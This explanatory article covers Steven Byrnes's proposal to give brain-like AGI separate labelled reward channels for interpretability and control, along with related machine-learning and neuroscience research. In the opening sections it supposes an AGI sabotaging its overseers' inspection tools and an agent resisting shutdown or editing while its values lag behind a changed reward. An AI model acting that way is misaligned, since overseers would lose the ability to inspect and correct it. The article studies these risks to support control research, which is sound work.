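# Steven Byrnes's Proposal for Multi-Dimensional Rewards in Brain-Like AGI

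## Reward, value and the two problems Byrnes set out to solve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a signal that scores what just happened. On January 4, 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a change to that signal in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who study the risks of advanced AI publish and debate. The post concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Byrnes suggested keeping the signal in several labelled parts instead of one total, so that people could see what makes a plan attractive to such a system and change its motivations immediately.

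Byrnes is a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit research institute, who focuses particularly on the algorithms of the brain. The safety work began as a hobby. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes dates the blogging to 2019 and reports working on the same main threat ever since. The 2021 proposal came early in that career. Byrnes labeled the post "brainstorming" and warned readers that its author was still learning the subject and might be reinventing other people's work. By August 2021, when Byrnes added a more confident note, Byrnes had come to believe that the human brain does roughly what the post describes and had learned of similar methods in machine learning.

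### The kind of AI the proposal is for

Byrnes's proposal concerns brain-like AGI, which *Reward Function Design* defines as AGI that works by algorithmic techniques similar to those the human brain uses to invent technologies or carry out complex projects. Nobody has built such a system. Developers build today's strongest AI on language models, which first learn to predict text, mostly text that people wrote.

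Byrnes gives an answer in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which announces a revision of an introductory series on the subject. Part of the answer is about capability. Humans developed language, science and a world economy from scratch, so an algorithm that works as the brain does could in principle do the same. Byrnes does not consider language models to be AGI. The test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and build it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human intervention. Byrnes judged the language models of the time to be nowhere near that. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI might arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be sooner or later.

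The other part is about control. Byrnes argues that language models more or less follow common-sense instructions because they learn mainly by imitating people, and that this benefit will not carry over to an agent that learns mainly from reward. The source code of a brain-like AGI would include a reward function, the rule that computes the reward, and programmers could write any rule they wanted. Byrnes expects that the wrong reward function would produce a system indifferent to human welfare, and he thinks no one yet knows the right one.

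The comparison with language models is the part of this argument most likely to become outdated, since those models improve from month to month. The point about control depends less on that comparison, because anyone who builds a system that learns from reward as the brain does will have to decide what to reward and find some way to inspect and correct the result.

### Reward, value and policy

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal", a definition that also appears in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward is a number that rates how good the latest outcome was for the agent. Without it, a pure reinforcement learner has nothing to learn from. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which would make random moves forever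 if its reward function always returned zero.

Reward often comes late. A chess player wins or loses only at the end, and a person may study for years before benefiting from a degree. An agent therefore learns a value function, which predicts the reward that will follow from a state, a thought or a plan. Byrnes describes every thought in the brain as having a value, and says a person thinks a given thought at least partly because its value is higher than the alternatives'.

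The policy is the set of learned tendencies that determine which thoughts or actions come up. When someone at dinner thinks of a joke, the policy brings it to mind, the value function determines how promising it seems, and the reward comes if people laugh.

Values have to come from somewhere, and a common way to learn them is temporal difference (TD) learning. The agent moves from a state s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r on the way. It then works out how far its earlier prediction was off:

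δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state it has just left and V(s′) the value of the state it has reached. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error: the gap between what the value function predicted and what the reward and the next prediction show. The agent then corrects the old value by some fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

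V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the agent values a state at 6, then receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state it values at 7. With no discounting (γ = 1), the outcome exceeds the prediction by 1 + 7 − 6 = 2. At a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the earlier state rises from 6 to 7. The update depends on the next state's value as well as the reward, so a state that leads to high-value states can acquire a high value even if no reward arrives there.

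All the quantities in these formulas are single numbers, or scalars, and Byrnes gives two reasons for this. First, a planner must rank its options to decide which is better. Second, it must learn which options to think of at all. The number of possible thoughts is astronomically large, so unpromising ones should rarely come up for comparison. The likelihood that a thought comes up is also a single number, which learning raises or lowers. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, has a separate output for each job. One estimates how good a position is, which Byrnes matches to comparing options, and the other proposes moves worth examining, which he matches to learning what to consider.

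A commenter on the post objected that comparison requires only an ordering, which many mathematical objects besides scalars can have. Byrnes accepted the correction but could not think of a useful, practical scheme that differs fundamentally from using scalars.

The single number is usually a sum, however. The human brain gives reward for eating when hungry and for learning that someone we respect likes us back, and as far as Byrnes can tell, it adds these to dozens of other contributions. Both of Byrnes's complaints begin with what happens after the addition.

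### A high value with no reason attached

Suppose programmers somehow work out that their AGI is having a metacognitive thought, a thought about its own thinking. The thought might be part of a plan to sabotage the tools they use to inspect and control the system, or it might be a harmless improvement to its reasoning that they would approve of. The thought's value would be high in either case, since the agent would hardly be pursuing it otherwise. Byrnes concludes that the value is useless for telling the two apart.

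More training would not help, because a more accurate value function would still predict only the total reward. An 8 that comes entirely from one source looks the same as an 8 made of 3 and 5. Byrnes points to another distinction that disappears in the same way, between final goals and instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means. In the textbook picture, a rational agent has a utility function that ranks the outcomes it might bring about, and its final goals can be separated from its instrumental ones. In a brain or a brain-like AGI, TD learning passes value back from ends to means, so both end up with higher or lower values.

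Byrnes mentions in the 2021 post that the programmers could also examine what the thought connects to in the AGI's world-model, its learned picture of how things work, or check when the same thought was active before. In the 2026 revision he is sceptical of relying on this kind of work alone. Some entries in a world-model may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of half-conscious habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if careful scrutiny can explain one entry, it would be hard to repeat for millions. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning as it ran, so its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to redo the analysis, while a less careful competitor let its own system run at full speed.

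These difficulties make an easy-to-get reading from the value function more attractive, even if it is crude. Byrnes hoped only for a reward system that would be "less than totally useless" for interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside a learned system.

### The delay after a change of reward

The other complaint concerns what happens when people decide that the reward was wrong and change it. Byrnes explains it with a story in which an omnipotent alien deletes a person's desire for respect and admiration from people they look up to. From then on, the person feels nothing when someone they admire is impressed by them.

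The person's behaviour changes gradually. When they make a joke among their favourite people and everyone laughs, they no longer enjoy the laughter. After a few evenings like this they stop trying to be funny, and later they may stop wanting to go out with these people at all. Other habits take longer to fade. The person has always watched football and thinks of themselves as a fan, but never noticed that they became one to fit in with their friends. Fitting in has to lose its appeal first, then being a fan does, and then they stop watching the matches. Byrnes expects a great many small habits to disappear this way over days, weeks and months, because each depended indirectly on the reward that the alien removed.

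This is a thought experiment, and Byrnes offers no data on people, but the same delay follows from the TD rule. For example, suppose an agent passes through four states in order, A, B, C and D, and receives a reward of 10 on leaving D, which ends the episode. The learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value, and there is no discounting. After enough practice, all four states have a value of 10 because each leads to the reward. The programmers then remove the reward, and the agent keeps passing through the states.

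| Episodes completed since the removal | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first episode, the agent moves from A to B, which still has a value of 10, so it finds no error and makes no correction. The same happens at B and C. When the agent leaves D, it has predicted 10 but gets nothing, so the error is −10 and V(D) drops to 0. In the second episode, V(C) drops to 0 because C now leads to a state worth 0. V(B) drops in the third episode and V(A) in the fourth. Until then, the agent's prediction at A is the same as it was before the reward changed.

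This rule is also fastest at a learning rate of 1. At 0.5, V(A) is still 9.375 after four episodes and takes twelve to fall below 1. Some variants of TD learning would shorten the delay by passing errors back over many steps at once, so the pace of one state per episode applies to the simplest form. But real plans have far more than four steps, and the football fan's habits come many steps before the reward that once reinforced them.

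Byrnes thinks it would be unrealistic to restart an AGI's training with a better reward, since training an early AGI would probably take at least a year. The programmers would have to change the reward in a running system and wait for the learned values to catch up. If they made the change for safety reasons, the system would meanwhile keep pursuing the aims that worried them. Byrnes compares this to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

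In later writing, Byrnes gives a further reason to worry about the interval before an agent's values catch up with a new reward. When an agent misbehaves, reinforcement learning researchers now turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to fail catastrophically once an AI plans well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to avoid. During the interval, an agent would still favour its old aims, and so would have a motive to avoid correction. Developers also could not make all their corrections in the laboratory, because a brain-like AGI would go on learning after its release into a world that they do not control.

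A commenter on the post objected that change is slow only in model-free learning, in which an agent stores values or habits without a model of how the world works. A model-based agent can predict the results of its plans, see that social approval is no longer rewarding, and switch immediately to whatever still is. The commenter added that psychologists test for this difference by changing the reward at the end of a maze and watching whether a mouse switches its route immediately or only after reaching the end several times.

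Byrnes did not quite agree, replying that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many different designs. Byrnes also thought the dispute was beside the point by then, having come to believe that the brain uses an algorithm similar in spirit to the one in the post. The four-state chain shows why the variety of designs matters. If a planner at A traces the whole route to the end, and its model includes the loss of the reward, it immediately calculates that the route is worth nothing. A planner that looks only two steps ahead relies on the learned value of the state it reaches. From A it reaches C, uses the old value of 10, and continues as before. It makes this mistake for two episodes, until V(C) falls to 0, while an agent with no foresight would go wrong for four.

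The commenter is right about planners that can follow every consequence through to the reward. But a person deciding whether to watch football doesn't plan this way, and an AGI with projects that run for years probably couldn't. Such an agent has to stop looking ahead at some point and rely on stored values, and Byrnes wanted programmers to be able to change those values immediately.

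## How separate reward channels are learned, read and reweighted

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes suggests that programmers pass each component of a brain-like AGI's reward to the learning system as a separate, labelled channel, instead of adding the components into a total. Early in training, one component might reward the system for correctly predicting the sounds of human speech. Later, programmers might speak a command while pressing a button that attaches reward to whatever thoughts the sentence brings up. Rewards for following commands could be divided further, with a channel for each command, because an overseer would want to know whether the system was working towards yesterday's command or last week's.

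### One update per channel

Suppose there are n channels. At each step the agent receives n rewards, r₁ to rₙ, and keeps a separate value prediction for each. It runs the TD rule once per channel:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + αδᵢ

A neural network with separate reward channels has several value outputs instead of one. Byrnes pictures the brain's value function as mostly a memorised lookup table, though he calls this view highly speculative. Each channel would be an extra column in that table.

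To compare plans, the agent multiplies each channel's value by a weight and adds the results:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + … + wₙVₙ(s)

All the weights start at 1. Byrnes leaves the policy as it was, with one set of tendencies for all the channels. The agent adds up the channels' prediction errors with the same weights and trains the policy on the total:

δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ

A positive total makes the thoughts that led to it more likely to come up again, and a negative total makes them less likely.

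Until someone edits the weights, the agent behaves exactly as an ordinary one would. The TD rule is linear (it only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants), so the n error formulas add up to the ordinary error for the total reward. Therefore, if the channel values add up to the ordinary value before an update, they still do afterwards.

The true values that the agent is trying to learn also add up this way. Under a fixed policy, a channel's true value is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards, so the true value of the weighted total reward is the weighted sum of the channels' true values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any choice of weights. Because the weights are not part of the channel predictions, people can change them without changing what any channel has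 to predict.

If the agent stores its values in a table, the channels' values add up to exactly what a single output would have learned. In a neural network, the channels share most of their connections, so learning about one can disturb another, and the total may differ.

### Reading and reweighting three plans

Take an agent with three channels, which reward it for following commands, satisfying curiosity and winning approval. It is considering three plans.

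| Plan | Command | Curiosity | Approval | Sum | Sum without approval | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The agent prefers B, and the channels show that 6 of its 9 points come from approval. B trails its closest rival, C, by 2 points on command and 1 on curiosity, and wins only because it leads by 4 on approval. If all three plans scored 6 on approval, approval would make up a large part of every total but would not affect the choice.

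Suppose the programmers decide the agent should not seek approval, so they set the approval weight to 0. A immediately scores highest, with 7 points. The change reaches distant values as quickly as near ones. In the earlier four-state chain, a zero weight would bring all four values down to 0 at once, whereas ordinary TD learning took four episodes.

Byrnes also suggests combining the channels in ways other than a weighted sum. One option is to take the minimum score, so that the agent does something only if it scores well on every channel. Under this rule C wins, because its lowest score is 2, while B's is 1 and A's is 0.

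The minimum depends on how the programmers measure each channel. If they had recorded approval with every score a quarter as large, B would have 1.5 for approval and C would have 0.5. B's minimum of 1 would then beat C's 0.5, although the plans are the same. A sum also depends on the units, but the minimum depends on where each scale has its zero as well. Subtracting 2 from every plan's approval score leaves the order of the sums unchanged, but it lowers C's minimum to 0, so B wins again.

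Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, have run into the same difficulties. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, list the choice of scale and zero point among the field's open questions. They add that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious rule might never act.

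Scoring plans by their lowest channel also complicates learning. Suppose an agent has only two channels, command and approval, and a plan earns 2 for command on its first step and 2 for approval on its second. The minimum of the totals is 2, but the minimum at each step is 0, so a value function trained on the step-by-step minimum would value the plan at 0. The agent therefore has to keep the channels separate until it compares plans. Byrnes does not explain how the policy should learn under this rule. If it kept learning from the summed errors, it would keep suggesting plans that the agent then rejects for their low minimum.

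### What the edited agent gets wrong

Byrnes writes that once people drop a component, the AI will calculate values "as if that component of the reward signal had never existed". The sum does leave that component out, but the remaining channels' predictions still reflect its influence. Those predictions depend on how the agent behaves, and the agent learned them while it was still pursuing the dropped reward.

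Suppose an agent can leave now and earn a reward of 3 in the command channel, or continue to a second choice, where it can take either 10 in the approval channel or 8 in the command channel. With no discounting, and as long as both channels count, it continues and takes the approval reward, so it learns that continuing brings 10 for approval and 0 for command.

The programmers then set approval's weight to 0. The agent compares 3 for leaving with 0 for going on, so it leaves. If approval had never been part of its reward, it would have learned to go on and collect the 8.

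The edit still raises the behaviour's value, judged by command alone, from 0 to 3. A standard theorem on policy improvement guarantees that an agent does at least as well as its old policy if it always picks the action with the highest value under that policy and its predictions are accurate. But the remaining error can persist, because an agent that always leaves never reaches the second choice and so has no experience that would correct the predicted 0 unless it sometimes explores. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, whose channel predictions describe the policy the agent has learned and do not show what to expect once the policy has adapted to new weights.

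Planning one step further solves the problem here. The agent's stored values at the second choice are correct, so if it imagines reaching that choice and making it under the new weights, it finds the 8.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, studied a related weakness in simulated mazes. Their basic agent stored predictions of which places it would visit. It could adjust when a reward appeared somewhere new, but had trouble when a barrier blocked a familiar route, because the stored predictions were still based on that route. They reduced the problem by having the agent compute more when choosing, or replay remembered experience between choices. In the example above, with a learning rate of 1, one replay of going on would raise that action's command value from 0 to 8, as long as the agent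 made the second choice under the new weights.

Training each channel to predict its own best result would not work. Command would predict 8 for going on and approval would predict 10. The agent could not get the total of 18, because the two results require different actions and it can take only one.

### Successor features

Byrnes searched the literature only briefly before publishing and found nothing close to the idea. Commenters named several precedents, and one considered successor features the closest because that method also splits the value function but not the learning of the policy.

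Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to reuse what they had learned when the reward changes but the world does not. They give the example of an animal for which food and water become more or less desirable as it gets hungry or thirsty. Their method describes each event by a list of features, φ₁ to φₙ, such as whether the agent has just picked up an object of a certain kind. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

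r = w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

The successor feature ψᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of φᵢ if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The value of the action, written Q, is then

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + wₙψₙ(s, a)

The agent can learn each ψᵢ by TD learning, with the feature in place of the reward. When the weights change, it computes the new value of each action by multiplying each ψᵢ by its new weight and adding the results. Byrnes's proposal is the special case in which the features are the reward channels themselves. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) also used rewards as the features in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, and pointed out that the successor features then become ordinary value functions, one for each reward.

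Successor features have the same flaw as the example of the two choices. In the experiments in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they significantly sped up learning on new tasks, but what the agent had learned still depended on the policy it had followed.

Barreto and colleagues partly fix this with generalised policy improvement. The agent stores successor features for several policies, each learned under different weights. Given new weights, it computes the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

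Suppose the agent in the example has also stored a policy learned for command alone. Under that policy, going on is worth 8. The best value for leaving is 3, so the agent goes on and takes the option worth 8 at the second choice. If it had stored only the old policy, it would still leave.

Barreto and colleagues prove that, with accurate predictions, the agent does at least as well as it would by following any one of its stored policies. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights:

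loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε)

Here φₘₐₓ is the largest magnitude the list of features can reach, d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent has trained on, and ε is the largest error in its predictions. The guarantee is strong when the agent has trained on similar weights. It weakens quickly as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards, because the factor 2/(1 − γ) rises from 20 when γ is 0.9 to 200 when γ is 0.99.

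The team tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent picked up objects on its way to a goal. The rewards for three kinds of object changed with each of 250 tasks, which lasted 20,000 steps each. The agent's average return was more than twice that of another method that also reused old policies, and that method's return was about twice that of ordinary value learning.

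All this assumes that the new reward is a weighted sum of the old features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) shows that this assumption can lead to large errors when the reward is highest at some preferred level of a feature. In Byrnes's proposal, programmers could therefore use a weight to make curiosity count for more or less, but not to reward a moderate amount of it most.

### Why Byrnes leaves the policy alone

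Changing the weights does not immediately change which thoughts come up. In Byrnes's example, the person who has lost the desire for admiration would still think of making a joke or turning on the football, and would sometimes do so from habit. But as soon as they considered it, the idea would no longer appeal to them.

Plan B shows how the habit would then fade. Suppose the agent's current thought has a value of 4, all from command, and plan B comes to mind. Ignoring discounting and immediate reward, the total prediction error used to be 9 − 4 = 5, which strengthened the tendency to think of B. With approval's weight at 0, the error is 3 − 4 = −1, so the tendency weakens the first time B comes up, without the agent first having to carry out B and be disappointed.

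Byrnes thinks that, even without editing the policy, the design could probably be an effective part of a system for controlling AGI. He thinks AGIs are dangerous mainly when they come up with clever new ideas that their programmers did not foresee, and that this kind of planning would almost certainly use the value function. The argument is weaker for harmful routines that an agent carries out without deliberating. An unedited policy may also fail to produce good alternatives, and the value function can evaluate only the plans the agent considers.

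Byrnes estimates that separate channels require a few percent more computation. Twenty value outputs add little to a typical neural network, because the connections to the outputs are a very small share of the total. Predictions might also improve, since the separate channels provide information about how the reward works. He estimates that the part of the brain responsible for value has about one-hundredth the volume of the neocortex, which he thinks holds the world-model and the policy.

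The brain comparison supports a low overhead, though perhaps not as low as a few percent. If twenty channels needed twenty times the volume, they would add volume equal to 19% of the neocortex, so the few-percent estimate depends on the channels sharing much of their machinery. In machine learning, MacGlashan and colleagues found that a simple version of separate channels performed worse than the standard algorithm, but that further changes to the training closed the gap.

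Byrnes estimated that splitting the policy as well would take several times the resources. A brain-like system gradually builds up sequences of thoughts and actions that have led to reward, so a separate policy for each reward would in effect require several neocortices in parallel, with no obvious way to blend them. He saw little added safety in doing this.

Machine learning researchers have found a more efficient way to learn many policies, at least on small problems. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that train a single policy network that takes the reward weights as an input. The weights vary during training, so the network learns suitable behaviour for many combinations and reuses much of what it learns. The tests use benchmark tasks such as simulated control problems, and it is unclear whether the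 approach would work in a system that keeps learning for years.

### Whether this is only a complicated single objective

In the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues, Byrnes noted that any rule that turns several values into one number can look like an ordinary objective with a longer formula. He then gave two advantages of keeping the values separate that no single objective can match, however complicated. People can inspect the separate values, and they can change the rule for combining them while the system runs. He compared changing the rule to the effects of hunger and nausea, which in his model of the brain raise or lower the score of the same plan to eat. Smith replied that the label was a matter of semantics, but that he would not call the method single-objective, because his agents combine the values when they choose an action, not while they learn.

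Byrnes added that the list of values might have thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary, or even millions. His estimate of a few percent does not apply to lists that long. If a network's last hidden layer has 1,000 units, going from twenty outputs to a million raises the number of connections from 20,000 to a billion.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues make a broader case for vector rewards, which have several components. They were responding to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence, and that such a reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

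One of their objections is that weighted sums cannot reach every good compromise. Suppose an agent has three possible policies, which earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result that weighted sums can reach every optimal trade-off. This is compatible with the earlier claim because the 2023 result allows the agent to act at random. An agent that tosses a coin between the two extreme policies earns (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4). So weights are enough if only the average matters, but not if each outcome matters separately, such as when one objective is safety and the coin toss gives all of it or none.

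The other main objection is that an agent trained on a combined reward has to learn again when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. They would have the car learn in advance a set of policies that are best for different weights, so that it can switch to a suitable one immediately if, for example, fuel becomes much more expensive. This goes further than Byrnes's design, in which the car would also revalue its options immediately, but its predictions for each route would still be based on its old way of driving. Vamplew and colleagues accept that learning from several objectives generally takes more computation, and that the extra computation grows with the number of objectives.

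## Evidence from machine learning and from the brain

Machine learning researchers were giving agents a separate value for each type of reward long before Byrnes made his proposal in 2021. They called this reward decomposition, and Byrnes missed it in a quick literature search. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars published a version in 2003, and Harm van Seijen and colleagues published another in 2017, both to make agents learn faster. In 2019, Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested using the separate values to explain an agent's choices, which is close to how Byrnes wanted to use them. A commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* also mentioned OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It had extra prediction outputs that its developers used mostly for diagnosis.

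### Whether people can use the readings

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether separate values help people who know little about AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. The agent had a value for each of six rewards, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort and the penalty for damaging a friendly one.

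Some participants saw only the game. Others also saw bar charts of the six values for each possible attack, saliency maps highlighting the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values, or both. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's choices and saw the explanation after each prediction. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

People who saw the bars gave better descriptions on average than people who did not, but of the individual groups, only the one that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the control group. The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's choices. No group became more accurate as the session went on, and for three of the choices the control group was the most accurate and the group that saw both explanations was the least accurate. Some participants who saw both found the amount of information confusing.

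The bars did reveal a flaw in the agent. They showed heavy expected penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when the agent was considering an attack on an enemy. The trained agent never seemed to attack its friends unless it had no alternative, but during training it had sometimes acted at random to explore, and its values still included the penalties for those accidents. This is the kind of discovery Byrnes hoped for, since the agent's behaviour gave no sign of the error. Only eight participants noticed the problem. All eight had seen the bars, but most of the participants who saw them missed it.

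Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people the narrower question of which of two rewards an agent prioritized. After screening, 127 online participants judged agents that drove on a simulated highway and 159 judged agents that played Pacman. The researchers gave each agent different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane. Participants saw either random moments from an agent's behavior or the moments when its choice mattered most, shown either as videos or as still images with reward bars.

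The bars improved people's answers in both games. Selecting important moments helped only in Pacman, and adding the selection to the bars made no significant difference overall. For the driver described above, people who saw bars with important moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars with random moments, a difference within the margin of error. Without bars, people were right 26% of the time with important moments and 18% with random ones.

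Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since the task was to identify priorities and the bars display them. The connection was even closer in Pacman, where the researchers worked out each agent's true preferences partly from the same values the bars showed. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can read such a chart, but weaker evidence that the chart describes the agent accurately.

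The agents also learned their values by van Seijen's method, in which each value predicts the best result for its own reward. Each bar therefore showed roughly how much of a reward the agent could get by pursuing only that reward from then on. Byrnes's channels would instead show what the agent expects given how it actually behaves.

### Finding and fixing faults in an agent

Developers can check each separate value against the rewards that follow. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI did this with an agent that learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Most of its predictions matched the rewards it later received, but its prediction for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The team found that this reward came many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime, so it could not tell how close the reward was. When they gave the agent a timer, the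 prediction improved markedly.

The agent sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash penalty, although that component could never be above zero. The team corrected this by constraining the sign of the predictions, which made the values easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's performance. They warn that such values are an agent's beliefs and may be false.

A high value may also have no effect on a choice, as when several plans all score 6 on approval. The team therefore measured each channel's influence by removing it from the total and checking how much this changed the direction in which the agent would adjust its action:

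Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q is the total value, Q₋ᵢ is the total without channel i, ∇ₐ gives the slope of the value as the action changes, and λ is a step size. Because Q is the sum of the channels' weighted values, the difference is the slope of channel i's weighted value, which is zero if the channel gives every action the same score.

The team used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and in many runs the robot stood still. The team lowered the penalty's initial weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training. Across ten trials, robots trained this way made more early progress than robots with a constant weight.

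Of these experiments, this one is closest to Byrnes's idea of control, because people read the channels, found an unwanted incentive and changed its weight. But the robots kept training throughout, so the experiment does not show how an agent behaves immediately after a change. All these studies used agents that play games or move simulated bodies, and none tested the proposal in an agent with abilities close to those that worry Byrnes.

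### Byrnes's model of decisions in the brain

In the August 2021 update to the post, Byrnes gave another reason for confidence, writing that the brain does "more-or-less exactly" what the post describes. He referred readers to a four-step model of decision-making.

Suppose someone thinks of fetching some crisps. Parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, generate the thought. Learned predictors that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors then score it. Each one answers a single fixed question, such as whether the thought will lead to eating, how much salt it will bring, or whether the mouth should water. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

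The scores go to the Steering Subsystem, Byrnes's name for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain mostly innate circuits. This subsystem combines the scores with information about the body. The thought gains points for the food if the person is hungry and loses points if they have just had a large meal. An approved thought gets stronger and can begin to direct movement, while a rejected one gives way to another.

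Finally, both learning systems improve. The verdict trains the cortex to propose better thoughts. If the person finds the cupboard empty, the Steering Subsystem also corrects the predictor that had forecast food.

Each brain learns its own concepts, so the genome cannot contain a reaction to the thought of crisps. A fixed list of scores solves this problem for evolution, because the genome can contain reactions to the scores, whatever thought produced them.

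In the model, as in the proposal, several predictions stay separate until the brain combines them to judge a thought. But "more-or-less exactly" overstates the match. Every channel in the proposal predicts a part of future reward, whereas most Thought Assessors predict something else, such as tears or the release of a stress hormone, and the Steering Subsystem determines whether that counts for or against the thought. The Steering Subsystem's rule for combining the scores is innate, whereas Byrnes wanted programmers to choose the rule and change it at will. In a longer account, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes suggested that no part of the brain does TD learning, the method the proposal uses for every channel, though Byrnes's later introductory series describes a brain circuit closely related to TD learning.

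In this model, the brain also has an ordinary value function, a Thought Assessor that predicts the verdict itself. The Steering Subsystem can accept that prediction or override it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes estimates that in rodents this predictor occupies perhaps 20% of the extended striatum, the region that holds the Thought Assessors, and that each of the others occupies a tiny fraction of a percent. The model is Byrnes's own hypothesis, and he does not present it as the consensus among neuroscientists.

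### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge best illustrates the model. They used rats that had never been short of salt. A lever periodically came out of the wall for eight seconds, and as it withdrew, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, although they had not tasted salt since the injections.

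Ordinary TD learning cannot produce this change. The lever had a negative value, and nothing had happened since to correct it.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain the result with a model that has the same equations as Byrnes's channels. In it, the brain learns a value Vᵢ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and the body's current needs set the weights, mᵢ. The team suggests that each weight could depend on the gap between the body's ideal and present levels of a substance. Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt. A rat with plenty of salt might have a weight of −1 for salt, which gives the lever a value of −1. If the injection changes the weight to 2, the lever's value immediately becomes 2 without relearning.

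Other researchers attribute the result to model-based planning, in which the rat predicts that salt will follow the lever and judges the salt by its present needs. Another explanation is the successor representation, in which the brain stores how often the animal expects to be in each future state and multiplies these figures by the new rewards. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may also plan in such tasks, but they argue that both alternatives need complex computation that researchers usually locate in the cortex, while fruit flies adjust to their bodily needs without a cortex. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three types of reward, their model did about as well as the successor representation while storing 108 numbers instead of 1,296.

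All three explanations require some way for the rat to recognize that salt is now good, since it had never experienced this. The experiment therefore supports an innate rule for judging salt more strongly than it supports separate learned values. Byrnes also mentions a simpler possibility, that the rats were sometimes slightly short of salt as they grew up and tasted a little in their feed, so an ordinary value function could have learned the rule. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

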